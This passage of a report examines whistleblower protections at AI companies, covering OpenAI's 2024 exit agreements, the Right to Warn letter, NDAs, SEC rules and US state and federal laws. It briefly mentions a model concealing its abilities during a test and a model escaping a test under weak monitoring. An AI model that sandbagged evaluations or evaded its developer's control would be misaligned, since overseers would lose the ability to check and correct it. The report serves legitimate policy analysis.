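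AIWI's *AI Companies* distinguishes between publishing a whistleblowing policy and publishing evidence that it works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how many people left the company after making a report. None of the six developers it rates publishes this evidence regularly, although Anthropic has disclosed some information about how its channel is used in a review with the evaluation group METR. By comparison, 54% of the roughly 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Google's whistleblowing system ranked in the bottom three in an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands.

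### Whether staff know and trust the channels

There is little evidence on how well staff at AI companies understand their internal reporting channels. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors at frontier developers and concluded that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. It did not publish how many people it interviewed or how large that share was. One former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took whistleblowing training, which would discourage people who needed the training from taking it.

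Respondents to AIWI's anonymous survey gave similar reasons for caution. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* paraphrases another, who found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, report that all respondents had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't give the sample size, and the result would mean much less if only a dozen people answered. People who answer a survey from a whistleblowing organisation may also be more worried than their colleagues.

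AIWI has since designed a larger survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers concerns that staff could raise, which channels they know about and what stops them from speaking up. Every question is optional, including the one about the employer, which makes answering safer. Optional answers may make companies harder to compare, but AIWI doesn't intend to compare them.

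A company can check what its employees know without waiting for this survey. AIWI proposes testing a random sample of employees on their reporting options and rights, with the goal that 90% of them answer at least 80% of the questions correctly. The questions would have to be specific, because most people can guess that retaliation is against the rules, but fewer will know who receives a report about the chief executive.

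### What reporting figures can show

The best evidence that internal channels are useful comes from outside AI. Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies that used NAVEX's system. Companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and lower government fines. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

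In the study, companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, perhaps because the reports let managers fix problems before anyone sued. A high number of reports therefore doesn't necessarily mean more wrongdoing. But the study is observational, and well-run companies might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. All of the companies already had a hotline, so the study compares heavier with lighter use and can't show what happens when a company installs one. It also measures legal trouble, so it would miss harms that are legal and spread across many people.

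The 2025 edition of NAVEX's annual benchmark covers more than two million reports that about 4,000 organisations received in 2024. The median organisation received 1.57 reports per 100 employees. At that rate, an AI company with 3,000 employees would get about 47 reports a year. Many would concern colleagues' behaviour, which is what people mostly use hotlines to report, and perhaps only a few would involve a model. A little over half of the reports in the benchmark were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 46%, in whole or in part.

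A much lower number could mean that employees have little to report, that they are afraid to report it, or that they don't know the channel exists. To find out which, the company has to ask people who did not report anything. Suppose the chatbot company has 400 employees and received one report last year, compared with about six at the median rate. It runs an anonymous survey and gets 300 replies. The single report is alarming if 30 people say they saw the company conceal or ignore something serious, but looks healthy if only two do.

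If the findings register lists five severe findings that are months overdue and nobody has reported any of them, the researchers have probably given up on the channel. A sudden rise in reports is also ambiguous, since it could follow a scandal or a good training session. The share of anonymous reports can help interpret the rise, because people who trust the channel are more willing to give their names.

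Some whistleblower advocates think employees should avoid internal channels altogether. The National Whistleblower Center generally advises this, especially when a company's legal department runs the channel. AIWI cites figures that seem to support this advice from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. About 75% of people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first raised the matter internally, but internal reporters made up 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented.

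The two figures describe different populations, because award recipients are a small and unusually successful group. If the populations were the same, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC. Employers also often can't punish an external reporter because they never learn who made the report. The figures still give a worker good reason to get independent legal advice before making a high-stakes internal report, as AIWI recommends. But if everyone skipped the internal channel, companies would lose the chance to fix a dangerous model within days, which a regulator could rarely do.

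### Objections to reporting channels

Managers often worry about false or malicious reports. In the NAVEX figures, more than half of reports are unsubstantiated, but such a report may be true and impossible to prove, or an honest mistake. The usual safeguard, which OpenAI's policy follows, is to protect anyone who reasonably believed their report and punish only those who knew it was false. The accused person also needs protection, so the investigator should keep their name confidential and hear both sides before reaching a conclusion. In the chatbot case, these steps would protect the sales manager who copied the wrong figure.

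Anonymity is harder to protect when few people had access to the information. If only three people saw the test results, the product director will quickly guess who reported them, however good the software is. The case handler should warn the reporter of this before acting and ask which details would identify her. Sometimes the investigator can hide the source by starting a routine audit of every figure the company has sent to the city that year and interviewing 20 people. This takes longer, so it isn't an option if the harm is urgent. In a very small team, the company should assume that anonymity will fail and focus on monitoring how managers treat all three people.

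Investigators may also lack the skill to judge a technical report. A compliance officer with a background in bribery cases can't tell whether a model concealed its abilities during a test, and the people who can may have built it. OpenAI's policy provides for subject-matter experts but, as AIWI pointed out, doesn't specify whether they come from inside or outside the company. A frontier developer could keep two or three outside experts under contract, with security clearance arranged in advance, so that paperwork doesn't delay an investigation. Workers can also get a technical opinion before they report. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information.

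Employees can also raise concerns with outside reviewers, and Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews to reduce self-censorship. These help employees who are afraid to speak in front of a manager, but they help less if an employee thinks that talking to the reviewer at all could get them fired.

That fear became more plausible at OpenAI in autumn 2026, when the company fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the attack on Hugging Face. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. They deny that their dealings with outsiders went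 beyond their job mandates. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

Koch founded AIWI and wrote the article with two other critics of the company, so the account is not neutral. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the information it wants to protect, but the researchers' colleagues can't check this either. The researchers argued that the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI publicly responded to that claim, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

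The company's reporting policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, so employees who brief evaluators need to know exactly which disclosures are authorised. Before each outside review, the company could give its staff a written list of the topics and documents they may discuss, and promise not to discipline anyone for staying within it. If executives later want to dismiss an employee who took part, a board committee could examine the evidence first. The committee could still approve dismissing someone who had leaked secrets, and the remaining staff would know that the executives under review had not made the decision alone.

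## Contracts and pay that keep staff silent

Before using any reporting channel, a worker has to consider the agreements she has signed and how much of her pay the company still controls. Both can keep her quiet even if nobody threatens her.

### What each instrument deters

Employees usually sign an NDA when they join, and it still binds them after they leave. Its proper use is to stop them from giving the company's training methods to a competitor. But some NDAs define confidential information so broadly that a failed safety test counts, so an employee may think she can't discuss the failure with anyone outside the company.

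A former employee bound only by an NDA can write that the company launches products too fast, as long as she reveals nothing confidential. A non-disparagement clause would prohibit even that criticism. Companies often include these clauses in exit agreements, so the clauses mainly silence former staff, who could otherwise speak without risking their jobs.

Under forced arbitration, an employee agrees in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. This doesn't forbid reports, but it makes the outcome of a retaliation claim harder to predict and hides the dispute from colleagues who might face the same treatment. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that legislators stop companies from requiring arbitration before a whistleblower can use the law's remedies.

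Equity, meaning shares or similar rights, vests once an employee has worked long enough to own it. Anyone fired before then loses the unvested part, which discourages staff from doing anything that might get them fired. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which engineers at Anthropic have median total pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) is equity. OpenAI has reduced this risk for new staff, who no longer have to work there for six months before any equity vests, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025).

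Vested equity belongs to the employee, but she may be unable to sell it. Shares in a private company have no open market, so staff mostly sell through tender offers, which are sales the company arranges and controls. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, interviewed Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares. He can't sell them until the company goes public and a lockup period ends. A company loses most of its control over sales at that point, so this pressure should weaken. Owning shares can still discourage criticism, because a critic who lowers the share price loses money too. Ho took that risk when he publicly called the leading AI companies overvalued.

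Workers on employer-sponsored visas may lose the right to stay in the country if the company fires them, and having to leave makes it harder to pursue a retaliation claim. Ganz and Koch propose letting these workers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that what they reported happened.

Outside testers may have no salary or shares at stake, but they need access to the models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that a company can end this access by suspending an account or invoking its terms of service. Researchers who test a system without an invitation also risk a lawsuit. Because companies need to be able to cut off people who misuse a model, it is hard for a tester to prove that they were cut off for an inconvenient finding instead.

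### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting AI progress. In 2023, he told Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", according to a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald.

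OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed its terms on 17 May 2024, in a passage Willison quotes on his blog. The agreement banned criticism of OpenAI for life, and even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Companies normally pay departing employees extra for their silence, but OpenAI offered only what they had already earned.

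A second story in Vox, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. A separation letter required staff to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their equity, and in two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks to review it, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then warned him in new documents that he would be shut out of future tender offers if he didn't sign. That would have left him with his shares but no obvious way to sell them.

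Kokotajlo refused to sign because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He later valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, while TIME put it at about $2 million. On LessWrong, he estimated that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. Even without signing, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

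OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. On 18 May, Altman apologised for the provision and said he hadn't known about it. But four days later Vox published incorporation papers, signed by Altman in April 2023, that gave the company broad powers to cancel equity or block its sale. Altman may not have read those clauses, but as chief executive he was responsible for what he signed.

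On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and released former staff from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. On those terms, Kokotajlo should have kept his shares. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier, but it did not publicly reverse course until six days after the first story.

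OpenAI still controlled share sales. In late May, a former employee asked whether it would ever exclude people from these sales. OpenAI later told CNBC that all eligible current and former staff had been offered the same price, according to a story republished by Newsio (2024). But a later CNBC story, also on Newsio (2024), reported that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell up to $2 million of shares, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. That June, OpenAI promised to treat both groups equally and withdrew a provision that some feared would let it buy back shares whenever it chose. Fortune (2024) adds that earlier offerings had penalised people who went to work for competitors.

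In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to accept a brief accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Fortune, 2025). Anyone bound by the old exit agreement would have risked losing their equity by joining them.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

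The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, to leadership office hours and regular question sessions with the board. This described what staff could already do, and didn't commit the company to the letter's four demands:

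1. **No agreements that ban risk-related criticism, and no retaliation through vested pay.** This demand has made the most progress. OpenAI had just dropped its standard clauses. Anthropic later removed its own and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns, as AIWI reports. But these are company promises. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that OpenAI's reversal did not change the law, so another company could still propose similar terms.
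2. **A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.** OpenAI and Anthropic now accept anonymous internal reports, as California requires of large frontier developers. Anonymous access to independent experts comes from AIWI, not from the companies.
3. **Freedom to raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, while protecting trade secrets.** Progress here is mixed. Neel Nanda, the only signatory to give his name while still employed at one of the companies, continues to lead a research team at Google DeepMind, and two of the former OpenAI signatories now work at Anthropic. On the other hand, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026, partly over their dealings with outsiders, may have made staff more cautious.
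4. **No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information after other processes have failed.** This has made the least progress. Ganz and Koch campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, yet they advise US legislators against protecting public disclosures because it would be unprecedented there. They acknowledge that international best practice does protect them when the danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed.

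The signatories limited their fourth demand by accepting that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it before going public.

### Why unenforceable clauses still work

A court might refuse to enforce many of these contracts against a whistleblower, and probably wouldn't enforce the broadest NDAs, but that helps only employees who know this and can afford to rely on it. For *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, interviewed specialists about the problem. Most said that vague or overly restrictive NDAs discourage reporting. Some also mentioned the cost of asking a lawyer and the fear of an expensive legal battle.

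*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI employee who had not known of any government reporting channel and believed that using one would have breached the company's confidentiality agreements. That belief was probably wrong, at least for reports of lawbreaking, but it would have stopped the employee from reporting as effectively as a valid contract forbidding it.

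Even with good legal advice, a former employee may have a financial reason to stay silent. Suppose she has $1.7 million in vested shares, and her lawyer thinks there is only a 5% chance that a court would let the company cancel them. Her expected loss from speaking is $85,000, before legal fees. If the shares are most of her savings, she may reasonably refuse even a small chance of losing them.

GAO relied mainly on interviews with officials at four agencies and specialists from six organisations. These interviews can't show how many reports NDAs prevent, because nobody can count the people who never came forward. The most direct evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its officials told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate with investigations, or had limited what they said, because of an NDA. Some NDAs also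 require people to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement, which officials said gives the company time to prepare its answers before investigators have the facts.

### Rule 21F-17

Federal agencies treat such clauses differently. The FTC has declared that contracts impeding its investigations are unenforceable. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles many retaliation complaints, won't approve a settlement that stops a worker from reporting to the government in future. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a company for the clause itself.

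The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action to impede someone from communicating with the agency about a possible violation of securities law. A company can break the rule by getting an employee to sign a restrictive agreement, even if it never enforces the agreement and nobody stays silent because of it. This gives company lawyers a reason to remove the restriction before anyone has to test it in court.

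Between the start of its whistleblower programme in 2011 and November 2024, the SEC brought 32 enforcement actions over attempts to impede reporting. Eleven of them came in fiscal year 2024, the most in any year. The largest penalty was $18 million, a little over a day's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, so the publicity might worry executives more than the fine. Ganz and Koch suggest setting fines for retaliation as a share of revenue. The SEC can't reverse a dismissal, but a worker who reported to it can sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

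The rule's biggest limitation for AI staff is that it covers only securities violations. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC alleging that the company's agreements required staff to give up whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* quotes one of the whistleblowers as saying the contracts sent the message that the company did not want employees talking to regulators.

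The complaint connected AI safety with securities law by arguing that OpenAI had misled investors when it failed to meet its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues, who described the case as unresolved in June 2025, point out that a company that never promised to be safe could not mislead investors in this way, so its employees would have less protection. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to create an equivalent of Rule 21F-17 for AI, because the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make such clauses unenforceable against whistleblowers but would not penalise companies for writing them.

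### What a company may keep secret

Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Trade secrets, such as training methods and supplier lists, give a company an advantage because competitors don't know them. Security details, such as an unrepaired flaw or the way the company protects its models, could help an attacker. Some safety findings are themselves dangerous, such as a prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen.

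A worker can usually report a danger without revealing such details. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a safety testing method could be a trade secret while a result showing substantial risk might not be. In the benefits chatbot example, the evaluator can tell an authority that the company concealed a 12% error rate and leave out how it trained the model. Someone reporting the pathogen prompt could describe what the model did and give the exact prompt only to officials equipped to handle it.

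If a report does require trade secrets, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but not to journalists. The exemption is for reporting suspected violations of law, so a contract has to go further if it is to protect reports of dangers that are legal. Here is an example of such wording:

> 1. You will keep confidential our trade secrets, personal data, security details that could help an attacker, and technical information that could help someone cause serious harm.
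> 2. No agreement with us stops you from reporting a suspected violation of law, or a serious danger to health, safety or security, to a regulator, law enforcement agency or legislator. This applies even if the danger breaks no law. You may include confidential information the recipient needs, if you send it securely. You do not need our permission and do not have to tell us. You may keep any reward.
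> 3. You may discuss a concern, and this agreement, in confidence with your own lawyer.
> 4. You may criticise us publicly if you do not reveal information covered by paragraph 1.
> 5. We will not punish you for doing any of these things. In particular, we will not cancel, reduce or buy back your vested equity, or exclude you from a share sale.

A lawyer would need to adapt this to local law, especially where officials have classified some of the information. California requires separation agreements with a non-disparagement clause to state that employees may still discuss *unlawful* acts in the workplace. Paragraph 2 is broader than that statement, and it also names legislators. OpenAI (2024) said in its policy that it "does not prohibit" reports to authorities, but Wilson and colleagues thought this did not appear to include Congress and might not be a promise not to punish people for reporting.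 Paragraph 5 makes that promise explicit. It also covers share sales, which OpenAI used as a threat after one former employee resisted its first threat.

Paragraph 2 covers only information the recipient needs. This limit is meant to stop a disgruntled employee from handing over thousands of files, which companies may worry about, and the company could still act against someone who copied files unrelated to the report. For outside testers, the agreement could add that the company will not withdraw access because of a finding and will give written reasons if it suspends an account for misuse. The tester could then ask someone outside the product team to review the suspension.

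## What United States law protects

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws make exceptions for people who report certain things to certain recipients, so a worker who tells the wrong person can lose the protection even if her report is true. No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that federal protection for other workers mostly depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report. AI staff rely mainly on state law and on two federal laws that apply when a company misleads investors.

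Four invented findings help to show what these laws cover:

- The hiring model: software that a company sells to employers gives disabled applicants lower scores than equally qualified applicants without a disability.
- The weapons test: a new model gives novices enough help to make a weapon that could kill thousands of people.
- The dependence finding: a chatbot makes some adult users emotionally dependent on it, and breaks no law.
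- The false statement: a company tells the public that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, but its own assessment found that it does.

The main laws differ in almost every way, but all of them protect a worker whose belief was reasonable, even if it turns out to be mistaken.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom | Proof of retaliation | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
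| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of federal, state or local law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | The report contributed to the punishment; the employer must then prove it would have acted anyway | Damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53 | Certain safety staff at frontier developers | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's rules for developers | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, safety colleagues who can investigate | Same as 1102.5 | Legal fees, early court order against retaliation |
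| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies (including legislators) | The employer acted because of the report; it can defend itself by showing other grounds | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders, some other fraud, breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Same as 1102.5 | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses, legal fees |
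| Dodd-Frank | Employees who have reported to the SEC | Violations of securities law | The SEC | The employer acted because of the report | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |

None of them clearly protects a worker who goes straight to a journalist.

### California's general law

Section 1102.5 applies to California employers of every kind, including AI companies too small for the newer AI laws to cover. It protects employees' reports even when reporting is part of their job. Otherwise, a company could argue that an assessment researcher who reported an illegal hiring model was only doing her job and was therefore not protected.

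The section requires a suspected violation of law but does not specify who must have committed it. That helps an employee who reports the hiring model, because the employer that rejects the applicants may be the one breaking disability law. The seller could be liable too. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, whose software screens applications, had acted as an agent of the employers using it.

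The researcher should write that she believes the model breaks disability law. If her finding gives only the difference in scores, it may look like a quality problem, and her manager could later say he didn't know she was reporting something illegal.

If the company then dismisses her, she has to show that the report contributed to the decision, but not that it was the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Suppose the company says it dismissed her for missing two deadlines. If three colleagues missed as many and kept their jobs, it will be hard for the company to prove that it would have dismissed her without the report.

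Even with this rule, retaliation can be hard to prove. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. To use section 1102.5, someone in her position would need evidence that her objections contributed to the firing. She would also have to show that she reasonably believed the launch would break a law, such as one protecting minors, because the section does not cover an objection that a product is merely unwise.

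The section does not cover independent contractors, and it lets employers act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. The federal exemption for giving trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer reduces that risk, but only for people who know about it.

### SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make materially false statements about how they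 are carrying it out.

The law protects two kinds of report. One concerns a breach of those duties. The other concerns a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines narrowly. The developer's model must be likely enough to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, for the risk to be foreseeable and material. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

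- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The weapons test fits this definition well, unless the model only repeats information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. Most other findings do not fit. For example, if a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides over a year, the deaths would exceed the threshold many times over but would not qualify because they were not a single incident.

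The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face might not have met this threshold. A model that breaks out of a test has evaded its developer's control, but the employees would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that an escape could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They might have done better to argue that the company was not following its published framework, if the framework covered monitoring during tests.

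SB 53 also protects only "covered employees" from retaliation, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biosecurity evaluator is clearly covered. An engineer who maintains the computers that run the tests might not be, and a researcher who interviews benefits claimants almost certainly is not. SB 53 therefore does not protect many of the people who produce findings through stakeholder engagement. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, so a worker who is unsure whether she is covered can ask whether she should have received a notice.

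The anonymous channel is for the same employees, and only large frontier developers must provide it. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or breach, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has *reasonable cause* for that belief, which is a stricter standard. Someone whose fear is honest but poorly founded is therefore entitled to updates but may not be protected from dismissal.

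Because SB 53 is a state statute, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of it. A salesperson who learns that a large developer ignored its own safety framework is protected if she reports the breach to a government agency, even though she is not a covered employee under SB 53. But neither law protects her if she reports a catastrophic danger and the company has followed every rule.

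From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the reports that covered employees have made. It may provide the first official evidence of whether anyone is using the law.

### New York

New York's section 740 comes closest to what AI staff need. Since January 2022, it has protected reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The danger does not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths, and protection does not depend on the worker's job title. Individual contractors have the same protection as employees.

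A worker who wants to report a problem to a public body must first make a good-faith effort to notify her employer and give it a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence, would conceal the problem, or already knows about it and will not act. A findings register could be very useful for showing that the supervisor knew, because an overdue entry with his name on it is good evidence.

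The word "specific" is likely to cause the most trouble. "This model could be misused" is too vague, while "In 14 of 20 trials, the model corrected a mistake that had stopped novices from producing a toxin" describes a specific danger. The worker should not, however, put the correction itself in an ordinary email.

Section 740 is limited by geography, so it is of little use to an engineer who lives and works in San Francisco, even if her company has an office in Manhattan.

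New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles SB 53 in requiring safety frameworks from large frontier developers and reports of serious incidents. Those reports are due within 72 hours. The act has no whistleblower section, but it makes more conduct illegal, so once it is in force, an employee in New York who reports that her company hid an incident can rely on section 740's protection for reports of lawbreaking. She does not have to show that the incident was dangerous enough to qualify.

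### When a company misleads investors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud against shareholders. It applies to Google, Microsoft and Meta, and to Anthropic since its stock market debut in late 2026. A safety finding is relevant if it differs materially from what the company has told investors. An employee can report the discrepancy to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. An employee who faces retaliation has only 180 days to file a complaint with the Department of Labor. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that the employee does not have to prove the company meant to retaliate.

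The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can also help staff at private companies, because selling private shares by deception can violate securities law. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have already reported to the SEC. It does not protect an employee whom the company fires after she tells her manager but before she reports to the SEC. Under the Act, people whose information leads to sanctions above $1 million can also receive 10–30% of the money the government collects, and people outside the company can qualify too.

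Both laws exist to protect investors, so they cover safety only incidentally. If a company honestly discloses a serious danger, it may not have misled anyone, and neither law would then protect employees who report it.

### How the four findings fare

| Finding | California 1102.5 | SB 53 | New York 740 | Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring model | Yes, if she reasonably thinks it breaks disability law | No | Yes, if the unlawful practice is her employer's | Only if the company misled investors about it |
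| Weapons test | Only if the company also broke a rule | Yes, for covered employees | Yes | Only if the company misled investors about it |
| Dependence | No | No | Perhaps, with evidence of serious and specific harm | Only if the company misled investors about it |
| False statement | Yes | Yes, for covered employees | Yes | Yes, if the statement would matter to investors |

Employees have the strongest protection when they report a company's false statement, although the weapons test may reveal a much greater danger. Legislators and courts have long experience with lies, and an investigator can compare what a company said with what it knew. Most courts lack the expertise to judge whether a danger is substantial.

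This suggests that the worker with the dependence finding should check what the company has told the public. If the company advertises the chatbot as good for lonely people while its own study found the opposite, the advertising may break consumer protection law, and section 1102.5 would then cover her report. She should also check whether the product is actually lawful. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to give extra protection to users they know are minors.

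If the company has said nothing misleading and broken no rule, she has little protection outside New York if she acts alone. Federal labour law may protect her if she and her colleagues raise the matter together as a concern about their working conditions. Even in New York, she would find it hard to present a small average rise in loneliness across millions of users as a specific danger. She would have a better case if she could identify a group, such as users with a history of psychosis, and show what happened to them.

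### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Federal legislation could make protection depend much less on where a person works. The leading proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025 with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and four other senators from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House companion bill (H.R. 3460, 2025).

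Section 2 of the Senate bill sets out what a person may report. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire technology at or beyond the state of the art. Leaving a model's weights on a poorly protected server would count. An "AI violation" is either of the following:

- a violation of *federal* law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
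- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. The 2025 text already includes contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding them. The bill defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work, so it would apply to a hospital or a bank as well as to a frontier developer.

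Section 3(a) forbids employers from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing someone for a lawful report, or discriminating against them in any other way, including after they leave. The person may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, or a member or committee of Congress. Reports to a supervisor, or to someone else at the same employer with authority to deal with the problem, also count. This wording could leave a data labeller unprotected if she works for an outside firm and reports a danger to OpenAI's compliance team, because she has told neither her employer nor the government.

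Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, emphasises that workers would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law, only that they acted in good faith. The bill's text is slightly stricter, because a mistaken worker must have *reasonably* believed that the conduct was a violation or vulnerability. An evaluator who sincerely misread her own results might therefore still lose her case.

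Under Section 3(b), a worker enforces these rights by first filing a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If there is no final decision within 180 days, and the delay is not due to the worker's bad faith, she can sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The bill borrows its procedures from a whistleblower law for aviation workers, which uses the same "contributing factor" test as California. That law also gives workers only 90 days to file the initial complaint. The bill allows much longer for the later lawsuit, generally three years from when the worker learned the facts and six from the violation, but a worker who missed the 90-day deadline might still be unable to sue. Congress could fix this by writing a longer filing period for complaints into the bill.

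A worker who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses including legal fees, and any other appropriate remedy. Under Section 3(c), a contract cannot waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

### Possible amendments

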